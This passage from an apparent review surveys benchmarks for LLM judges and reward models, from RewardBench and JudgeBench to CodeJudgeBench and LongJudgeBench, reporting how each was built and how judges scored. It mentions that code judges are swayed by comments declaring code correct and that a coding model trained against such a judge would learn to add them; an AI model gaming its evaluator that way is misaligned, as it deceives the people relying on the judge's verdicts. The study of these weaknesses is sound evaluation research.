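A reward model wins a pair if it gives the right response the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. The overall score averages the sections and adds some older preference data at half weight because those labels are noisy. In a revised version of the paper, the best open model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall. It scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 97.3% on reasoning, which left little room in those sections to distinguish it from a better model. It scored 76.8% on the hard chat section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs.

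### How JudgeBench makes a pair

JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, removes the differences between models by having one model write both responses. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They collected hard questions with known answers: exam questions in 14 subjects from a set called MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and maths problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
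3. A program graded every response, by comparing its final answer with the key or by running its code on tests.
4. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses again with the key in front of it. The researchers dropped any response on which the two graders disagreed.
5. They discarded every question that GPT-4o had always got right or always got wrong.
6. From each remaining question, they paired a right response with a wrong one.

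Of 1,400 exam questions, 347 had both right and wrong responses, and the researchers kept 11 of these per subject. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

If several models wrote the responses, a judge could learn to spot the better model, or favour its own responses. A weak model's mistakes might also be too obvious. GPT-4o's right and wrong responses look much alike, averaging 562 and 561 tokens respectively (a token is a word or part of one). The selection in step 5 also makes judging harder. Tan and colleagues reason that a model which can't answer a question consistently will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

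The drawback is that the test is unusually hard for the model that wrote the responses. To measure this, the researchers made 270 more pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. On Claude's pairs, GPT-4o scored 53.9% and Claude scored 44.8%. Each model ranked below the other on the pairs it wrote, so it is safer to compare judges that did not write any of the responses.

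### One question from start to finish

One of the exam questions asks which of ten muscles, lettered A to J, is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right. The answer is I, the left lateral pterygoid, which pulls the left side of the jaw forward and so swings the chin to the right. The prompt tells the model to end by writing its chosen letter five times, which makes the answer easy for a program to find.

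In one response, GPT-4o reasoned correctly and named the right muscle, but ended with "IIIIi". The program looked for five identical capitals, so it marked the response wrong. GPT-4o-mini marked it correct, and the response was left out of the benchmark because the two checks disagreed. Without the second check, it could have been labelled the wrong answer in a pair, and a judge that recognised it as correct might have lost the point.

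A valid pair would need one response that ends in "IIIII" and another that ends in, for example, "EEEEE", the answer for the right lateral pterygoid. The second might explain, just as fluently, that the jaw moves to the right because the muscle on the right pulls it there. The judge compares the two in both orders. Tone and length don't help, so the judge has to know how the muscle works or find the flaw in the second response's explanation.

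### How close to chance the first judges were

When JudgeBench came out, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that made it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. o1-preview scored highest, at 75.4%. It was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

GPT-4o was unreliable on JudgeBench's pairs, but it did much better than random guessing. Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe it as "just slightly better than random guessing", which they put at 50%. A judge scores 50% if it picks a response at random and sticks with it when the order changes. One that guesses afresh each time scores 33% at best, even with JudgeBench's lenient rule for ties.

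Requiring a judge to be right in both orders can lower its score a lot. Skywork's 70B judge, which never called a tie, scored 57.4% and changed its verdict with the order on 18.3% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order on those pairs, so its accuracy in a single run was 57.4 + 18.3/2, or about 66.6%. The requirement doesn't lower the scores of reward models. The best of them scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the chance level was 50% for the reward model and much lower for Claude.

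### Style as a measured obstacle

JudgeBench keeps style constant, so it can't show how far style would sway a judge. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies it. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses. For maths and code, the researchers sampled right and wrong solutions and checked them automatically, as in JudgeBench. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people confirmed the errors.

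GPT-4o then rewrote every response, so that each exists in a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. Crossing three versions of the right response with three of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
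| Right: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right: detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Guessing gives 50% in every cell. A judge that always chooses the more elaborate response, and guesses when the styles match, would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would also be 50%, so the Hard score is more informative than the average.

In one item from the paper, a reward model scored a correct response above one wrong response but below another with the same error. The correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The first wrong response differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". The model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the correct response 4.48 and this one 4.47, which counts as a correct ranking. The second wrong response adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66.

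Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best of nearly 40 reward models, averaged 70.1%. Liu and colleagues report that it got 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, so it scored the wrong response with the more attractive style higher more often than not. Style isn't perfectly matched in the Normal comparisons either. In the chat section, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens, compared with 351 for the detailed right ones.

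### RewardBench 2 and the choice among four

By 2025 the original RewardBench had become too easy for leading models, and its prompts came from well-known tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore built *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty common benchmarks and found no overlap. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers.

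In all but one section of RewardBench 2, the judge has to pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. The longer list also makes the task harder, as in RMB's best-of-N test. If a judge prefers the right response to each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pick the right one out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). Models that led on the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the second, and some of that fall must come from the format. Wen, Niu and colleagues also argue in *IF-RewardBench* that comparing pairs of responses is too simple a test for judges whose verdicts will help to train models.

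The sixth section, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every right answer is rated above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 9, green 6 and the wrong answer, pink, 5. The ranking is correct, but the gap between red and green (3 points) is larger than the gap between green and pink (1 point), so a model trained on such scores would be pushed more toward saying "red" than toward answering correctly.

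| Section | Prompts | How the makers identified right answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two models agreed | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote of answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
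| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answered an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These are the top overall score in the revised paper and the best score by a Gemini model. In the paper's introduction, leading models still score below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on maths, so the top scores rose quickly. The leading models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

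Some labels are easier to check than others, as the third column shows. A program can verify that a response avoids the letter u. In factuality, the second-largest section, the label depends on two models agreeing, with only spot checks by people. If both models mark the same false claim as true, the benchmark will count it as true.

### Judging code

Programs suit this approach because tests can show whether they work. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers, built from 1,055 contest problems and covering three tasks. In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs. In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two fixes. In test generation, it chooses between two proposed tests, each made up of an input and the output expected from a correct program. The judge can't run code or call a tie.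 Each pair is shown in both orders and the results are averaged, so guessing gives 50%.

Of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 82.1%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 79.9%. Reasoning mattered more than size. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, while two non-reasoning 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging averaged about 56%. Qwen3-8B's lead over those two came from code generation and repair. On test generation it scored 54.1%, hardly better than guessing.

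Extra training for judging did not help here. The general reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 67.7%, while RM-R1-32B, a version of it trained further as a judge, scored 62.6%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that data sets for training judges contain too little code and too much general preference data.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the programs. Across 12 judges, average accuracy was 79.5% on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that pairs can only come from problems the model sometimes gets wrong, and those problems are harder when the model is a stronger coder.

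Details that don't affect whether a program works can still change a judge's verdict. Swapping the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Removing comments from the code lowered average accuracy only from 70.3% to 69.3%, so judges did not depend on comments much. In the July 2026 version of the benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added tests with renamed variables and misleading comments, and report that every judge was sensitive to such changes.

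*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2026) studied the same weakness in five programming languages. Longer variable names and comments declaring the code correct tended to make judges rate it more favorably, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 26.7 points under the worst of six such manipulations. Telling judges to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that code judges can match human verdicts on average but are sensitive to the prompt and the format of the task. If a developer uses a judge to train a coding model, the model will probably learn to add comments declaring its code correct.

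### How fast the difficulty wore off

| Benchmark | Items | Random baseline | Best early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 319 | 50% | 82.8% (GPT-4) |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 50% | 89.0% (ArmoRM, revised paper) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 25–33% | 75.4% (o1-preview) |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 50% | 70.1% (Skywork-Reward) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 25% for most sections | 84.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2, revised paper) |
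| CodeJudgeBench | 5,352 | 50% | 82.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

JudgeBench shows the change most clearly. In a later version of the paper, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 80.9% overall and got all 42 coding pairs right. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% with its separate reasoning step switched off, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%.

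These scores come from one run per pair, so they are not comparable with the 2024 figures. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the same comparison, ten points more than under the two-order rule. The new scores may also be slightly too high, because the kappas for Gemini and Claude, 0.84 and 0.88, are lower than such percentages would produce on evenly split labels. If the percentages leave out pairs without a clear verdict and the kappas count them as errors, the two judges were right on roughly 92% and 94% of all pairs. Even then, the benchmark has lost most of its difficulty. The gap between the two judges' reported scores is about three pairs, too few to say which is better, and a few wrong labels could explain a good part of the remaining errors.

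Similarly, 15 of the 21 judges score above 90% on the original RewardBench. In 2024, Tan and colleagues suspected that high scores on its reasoning section were partly due to training data that overlapped with the test.

Benchmark makers can restore the difficulty by repeating the JudgeBench procedure with a stronger model writing the answers, and CodeJudgeBench does much the same for code. But the procedure needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and these become scarcer as models improve. Of the same 1,400 exam questions, 347 were usable with GPT-4o and only 233 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model answered nearly all of them correctly, almost none would be usable, and benchmark makers would have to find harder questions whose answers can still be checked.

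### Judging or just solving

A judge can do well on such a benchmark without examining either response. It can solve the problem itself and pick the response with the same final answer. Suppose it solves a share s of the problems. When it fails, its wrong answer matches the wrong response a share m of the time, and otherwise it has to guess. Its accuracy in a single run will be:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m) / 2

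With m at one half, a judge that solves 55% of the problems scores 66%, and one that solves 95% scores 96%. The rise in JudgeBench scores since 2024 could therefore come entirely from models getting better at answering the questions. Common judging prompts encourage this strategy. The prompt behind JudgeBench's main results and CodeJudgeBench's prompt for general models both tell the judge to write its own answer first.

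Tan and colleagues tested the connection between solving and judging by having four models answer JudgeBench's questions directly. Overall, the solving and judging scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because guessing rarely solves an exam question with ten options but often picks the right response from two. The researchers had also chosen questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, which keeps its solving score from being very high or very low.

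On coding, Claude solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 pairs correctly, so it must have misjudged at least ten pairs on problems it had solved. On maths, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 21 of the 56 problems but judged 36 pairs correctly, including at least 15 on problems it had failed to solve. Some of those 15 could be lucky guesses, but guessing in both orders would get only about nine of the 35 pairs on unsolved problems right. The samples are small, but they suggest that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge answers to it well, and isn't always necessary.

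The reasons probably lie in the subjects. An error in a written calculation is visible on the page, so a judge may catch it without knowing how to finish the problem. A program, however, can look sensible and still fail on one unusual input. Writing its own solution doesn't show the judge that input, and the judge can't simply compare that solution with the responses, because two correct programs may look nothing alike.

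A judge that works by solving the problem itself is fine for grading maths homework at a level it has mastered, but not for grading work that is too hard for it. That is where a developer most needs to know whether the judge can find a flaw in someone else's argument, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that ability. Benchmark makers could come much closer to measuring it by having each judge solve the problems separately, then reporting its accuracy on answer pairs for the problems it solved and for those it didn't.

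## Tests made by planting a known change

Most requests have no answer key, but a benchmark maker can still know which of two responses is worse by damaging one of them. For example, suppose a request asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the correct response is "100 °C. The air pressure is lower up there." The judge should rate the response lower if a program changes 100 to 90, and the same if the program only puts each sentence on its own line. Nobody has to read the responses to label them, so labeling takes almost no work.

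That makes the method attractive where human labels are scarce, as they are in many languages. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-4 to judge Arabic responses without checking any of its verdicts against human judgments. The study cited results from the English MT-Bench as evidence that GPT-4 was reliable.

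### Damage by rule

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tested a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5 7B as a judge in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. A program damaged ten good responses per language in five ways. It cut off the last sentences, shuffled the sentences, altered numbers, deleted names, or padded the response with repeated sentences. Each kind of damage had two levels of severity, which gave 100 pairs of original and damaged responses per language. The judge compared the responses in each pair in both orders.

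When the judge named a winner, its accuracy was 0.835 in Hindi, 0.815 in English, 0.770 in Arabic and 0.660 in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs, and KC concludes that order mattered more than quality in that language. But the judge's success rate differed by only eight points between the two orders, so it did not simply prefer one position.

The gap between languages is suggestive at best. The pairs in each language all come from ten texts, so a difficult set of Swahili texts could explain part of the gap. The same rule may also do more damage in one language than in another. For example, the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. Altering numbers also has no effect on a response without any.

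KC kept the damage crude so that the labels would be beyond doubt. A judge that fails such a test is clearly unreliable, but one that passes may still miss a plausible false claim.

Even crude labels are correct only if the edit works as intended. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of correct and made-up answers in several languages, built to measure judges' biases. The researchers set a length limit for one-word verdicts and accidentally applied it to the models writing the answers too. The limit cut short the made-up answer in every Turkish item from one of the two models. This error made one bias appear where there was none and distorted another, and four separate checks missed it.

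### RAND's test kit

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the research organisation RAND Corporation, that generates such tests for any judge and rubric. In its label-flip test, a model rewrites a response so that it breaks the rubric, and the judge should reverse its verdict. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length, and the verdict should stay the same. The judge also scores identical copies of a response, which shows how much its scores vary when nothing has changed.

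The test covered four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) and four benchmarks. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, judges decide whether a response is harmful. In PERSUADE they score student essays from 1 to 6, and in AgentHarm they assess records of AI agents given harmful tasks. On average, the judges gave the expected verdict on 63% of the flipped responses in HarmBench and 50% in FORTRESS, which is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no verdict.

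Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes disrupt judges' scoring more than paraphrasing does, but the scores for identical copies make this doubtful for the essays. The judges matched the expected score on 42.5% of the essays with a changed layout and only 37.5% of the unchanged copies, so their poor results on essays can't be attributed to layout. On HarmBench, layout does seem to matter, since the judges matched the expected score on 56% of the changed versions and 68% of the copies. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted scoring more than layout changes did. Each benchmark supplied only about 10 to 16 items, so one or two verdicts can shift a judge's score by ten points.

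For AgentHarm, a model edited 16 agent records to add a violation. Three judges caught 14 of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this benchmark, caught 11. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records, mainly because safety training made the editing model tend to avoid writing violations. The same tendency may have weakened some of the flipped responses in FORTRESS and HarmBench, although a second model and a human reviewer accepted them.

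### Answers based on supplied documents

Many systems give a model some documents and ask it to answer from those alone. Checking such an answer is slow because people have to read the documents first. Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench for this setting. Its 2,000 pairs fall into eight groups of about 250, five for question answering and three for summaries.

A response can be more accurate than its rival but less complete, so the judge needs to know which matters more. The benchmark sets a fixed order:

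1. If only one response refuses to answer, the refusal wins when the documents lack the answer and loses when they contain it.
2. If both responses answer, the one that stays closer to what the documents say wins (faithfulness).
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

The two responses in each group are meant to differ at one of these steps. A model made answers less complete by removing the material drawn from some of the sources and expanding on the rest, which kept the length similar. It made answers less concise by inserting quotations from the documents. The pairs of summaries all come from existing human annotations.

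| What decides the pair | Where the pairs come from | o1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answer available | Model-written refusals | 96.0 | 87.6 |
| Refusal, answer missing | Model-written responses | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Mixed | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | Human annotations | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Completeness, questions | Mixed | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| Completeness, summaries | Human annotations | 63.7 | 53.4 |
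| Conciseness, questions | Mixed | 15.3 | 44.7 |
| Conciseness, summaries | Human annotations | 27.0 | 36.1 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 51.4 |

These percentages measure consistent accuracy, on which guessing scores 25%. Among 20 judges in 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best average, and SFRJudge-70B was the best of those trained specifically for judging.

A judge that always prefers a real answer to a refusal would get 100% on the first row and 0% on the second, without looking at the documents. Both judges lean that way, so o1's 96.0% is much less impressive than it looks. On conciseness in question answering, o1 did worse than guessing, probably because it tends to favour longer responses. The wordier answers in that group average 281 tokens and the concise ones 116.

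The judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when they counted only the verdicts that did. Naming the one relevant criterion instead of giving the judge the full order helped only slightly, so misunderstanding the order was not the main problem.

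Newer results on this benchmark come from reward models. In *RAGferee*, Coman (2025) trained models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples of document-based answers. These models beat reward models of over 70 billion parameters, trained on much larger general datasets, by 15.5 points. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models without such training, and most scored barely above chance (50% for reward models).

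Most of those open models favoured short responses, while o1 favoured long ones. This is because the scoring method adds up the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the response. Each logarithm is negative, so every extra token lowers the total. A bias in a benchmark result can therefore come from how researchers extract the verdict as well as from the model.

### One flaw in a long conversation

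If a benchmark maker edits only one sentence of a response, a judge can find the flaw by looking for the difference between the two texts. Son and colleagues point out that such near-identical responses are rare in real use. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by generating two conversations separately from the same documents. Only one of the conversations has a flaw, and the flaw is in a single turn.

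The better and worse conversations contain the same kind of challenge, so that a judge can't learn to treat the challenge itself as a sign of the worse one. For example, in both conversations the user asks something that the documents don't answer. The assistant invents an answer in the worse conversation and admits that it can't tell in the better one.

The judge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. There are seven types:

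- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled structure
- inventing an answer
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing a question that the documents answer

GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs about machine learning, biomedicine and finance, then checked that the intended flaw was present and that the documents supported everything else. This left 821 pairs. The researchers dropped 118 pairs on which all 21 judges succeeded or all failed. They audited 120 of the remaining 703 and found 17 with an unclear type of flaw or a wrong label. They removed these 17, along with the hardest 5% of pairs, where such problems were most common. The final set of 652 pairs probably still has some of these problems, because at the audit's rate about 80 of the unaudited pairs would have one, and the researchers removed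 only 34 pairs for difficulty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with a rating of 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. The ratings work like those in chess, with each pair treated as the judge's opponent. A lead of 92 points means Gemini's odds of getting any given pair right are about 1.7 times those of GPT-5.5. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, was rated 762. Weak judges tended to label every flaw as evasion, but leaving out the type of flaw hardly changed the ranking.

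GPT-5.5 ranked second partly because it wrote the test. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini stayed first. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did worse on the pairs they had written. The kind of flaw may explain the difference. JudgeBench uses mistakes that the model made while trying to answer correctly, so it is likely to miss them when judging. RankJudge uses flaws that the model produced deliberately, based on its own interpretation of the flaw.

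### Catches and false alarms

A judge that objects to everything will catch every planted flaw. *C2-Faith* (2026), which planted errors in written chains of reasoning, reports a milder case. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, 94.7%, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. OpenAI's o4-mini detected slightly fewer errors, 92.0%, but came out ahead once false alarms were subtracted. *EngTrace* (2025) counts a planted defect in an engineering solution as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and passes the original. By this rule, the four judges recognised at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

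Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into a pair of measures (they are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied long research documents):

S (invariance) = share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict

R (sensitivity) = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge changes its own

They argue that tests of judges mostly measure S, by checking whether length, layout or order affects the verdict. RAND's label-flip test already measured something close to R, but people did not decide which edits should affect the verdict.

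Neither S nor R is enough on its own. A judge that gives the same verdict to everything has a perfect S of 1, because harmless edits never change its verdict, but an R of 0, because real changes don't either. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has a perfect R of 1 but an S of 0.

| Judge | S | R | R − (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always changes its verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 |
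| Tosses a coin between two verdicts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the seven judges tested | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.264 |

The last column is Youden's J, here the rate of catches minus the rate of false alarms, and all three useless judges score zero on it. Some other ways of combining the numbers fail badly. For example, the harmonic mean of S and R is 0.50 for the coin and 0.48 for the seven judges. Chen and colleagues prefer to report both numbers because a single figure doesn't show whether a judge overlooks real changes or reacts to irrelevant ones.

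### Claims that outrun their evidence

They measured the pair on one narrow task, deciding whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." An edit can make it claim too much in two ways:

- Scope edits make the claim cover more cases, as in "The method may improve forecasts in all river basins." They widen the population, extend the claim to a neighbouring field, strengthen a word like "some", or turn a single observation into a general fact.
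- Strength edits make the claim more definite about the same cases, as in "The method improves forecasts in this river basin." They remove a hedge such as "may", delete a condition, or add a word such as "substantially".

The harmless edits changed the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses. Two other kinds of edit, meant to lengthen the sentence without changing the claim, turned out to be less harmless. The model that wrote the edits kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which is itself a claim. Even after the researchers filtered those out, one annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so.

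#### Why people set the labels

One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the judges came from neither family. Three people then labelled all 478 items independently, without knowing which sentence was the original. For each item, they chose the sentence that claimed more than the evidence allowed, or neither. On average, two labellers agreed on 85% of items.

The researchers kept an item if most annotators confirmed the intended effect, and dropped both kinds of lengthening edit because agreement on them was too low. This left 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 harmless edits. More than a quarter of the labels that the edits were supposed to guarantee failed human review.

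A model could not replace the annotators, because the benchmark would then contain only changes that models already recognize as broadening a claim. An earlier version of the study kept a scope or strength edit only if a checking model judged that the claim had become broader. In one batch, the model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but judging that it did not matter.

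#### What the seven judges noticed

Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers converted the grades to verdicts with a cut-off. They set the cut-off separately for each judge so that S was at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
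| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. The differences between judges are less exact than they appear in the table, because S still varies from 0.906 to 0.979 and a stricter cut-off raises S but lowers R. GLM's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, so it may have detected changes that its verdicts could not reflect.

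All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, although the gap is negligible for Llama. The average gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19. Among the scope edits, judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time and a widened population 29.9% of the time. Among the strength edits, they detected a deleted condition 37.9% of the time and a missing hedge 21.0% of the time. The deleted condition was therefore detected more often than the widened population, against the overall pattern. Another way of grouping the edits, devised after the results were in, fits the data somewhat better.

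The low R is worrying for anyone who uses such judges to check scientific summaries, where dropping a "may" can mislead a reader. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because the seven tested are mostly small or cheap models and the task covers only one kind of claim, in English. The best of the seven noticed six times as many changes as the worst, so a stronger judge might do much better. S is probably too high, because the lengthening edits that were dropped are the kind most likely to sway a judge.

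The researchers also did not run several planned parts of the study. They predicted that taking several verdicts, from one judge or many, would raise S without raising R, but did not test it. They also expected that telling a model to be accurate would make its claims narrower in scope but stronger in commitment. They present this second prediction as a result in the abstract and conclusion, but they have not run the experiment.

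Some support for the idea that judges are slow to change their verdicts comes from another field, safety evaluation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges new information about the situation in which a text appeared. The judges kept their verdict on most texts, even when the information was relevant.

### Planted flaws and real ones

All these tests assume that a judge that catches planted flaws will also catch the ones models make on their own. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), in which a model planted contradictions in scientific papers and automated reviewers tried to find them. Every reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. An edit can leave awkward wording that gives it away, and the audit of public label sets by Chen and colleagues shows how much a program can predict from surface features alone.

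Results on ContextualJudgeBench are more mixed. On faithfulness, o1 did much better on the partly model-made pairs than on those from human annotations, but it did worse on completeness and conciseness. The comparison is inconclusive because the partly model-made pairs are answers to questions, while those from human annotations are summaries.

Checking that each planted flaw looks natural is not enough, because a benchmark could pass that check and still leave out whole kinds of failure. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated them as more plausible than real student programs. But the models mostly wrote tidy programs with one textbook mistake, usually a wrong condition or an error at a boundary, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied.

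How hard a planted flaw is to find also depends on which model planted it. *FLAWS* (2025), which inserts errors into machine learning papers, found that GPT-5's errors were generally harder to identify than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The best model identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Some of the misses may not be real failures, because an inserted change is not guaranteed to be an error.

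Benchmark makers can instead collect mistakes that models make while trying to answer correctly. Franzone and colleagues did this for criminal law. Four models answered 100 questions from sets of retrieved passages, some of which lacked the answer, and the researchers built 1,220 pairs from the better and worse responses. Unlike planted flaws, these mistakes had to be found before the pairs could be labeled, and the researchers used an LLM judge to find them. When they rebuilt the pairs using other LLM judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. This suggests the labels are consistent, but the judges may make the same mistakes, as with RewardBench 2's factuality labels.

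## Expert judgements of long reports and agent runs

Most judge benchmarks use short responses. Chen and colleagues found that responses average 106 tokens in LLMBar, 195 in RewardBench and 446 in JudgeBench. Developers also use judges on far longer work, such as research reports and the records of AI agents' runs. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools like a search engine or a file editor.

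A long report is harder to judge than a short answer. The evidence for a claim may be many pages away from it, two sections can each read well but contradict each other, and the worst fault may be a topic that the report never covers. Length can hide such faults. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87.

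### LongJudgeBench

To test judges on such work, Chen and colleagues, who paid for the annotation of 640 research documents, assembled LongJudgeBench. Its 1,944 instances come from six data sets covering five kinds of work, and the outputs average 9,250 tokens.

| Data set | What the judge does | Instances | Mean tokens per output | Who set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Scores research reports | 200 | 18,013 | Three experts per report |
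| RealDeepResearch | Scores research reports | 640 | 10,131 | Two annotators per report |
| SurGE | Ranks four scientific surveys | 82 | 28,758 | Two experts per topic |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Picks the better piece of creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | Professional writing evaluators |
| VerifyBench | Decides whether a final answer is correct | 316 | 3,053 | At least two annotators per answer |
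| MA | Picks the more insightful medical review | 180 | 4,764 | Eight graduate students per pair |

The benchmark is somewhat smaller than its totals suggest. Each pair in the two picking tasks counts twice, once per order, so there are 1,591 separate items. The surveys and reports also raise the average length. Half of the creative pieces have fewer than 2,200 tokens, and half of the answers in VerifyBench have fewer than 1,700. The four surveys on a SurGE topic total about 115,000 tokens, and the judge has to rank them all at once.

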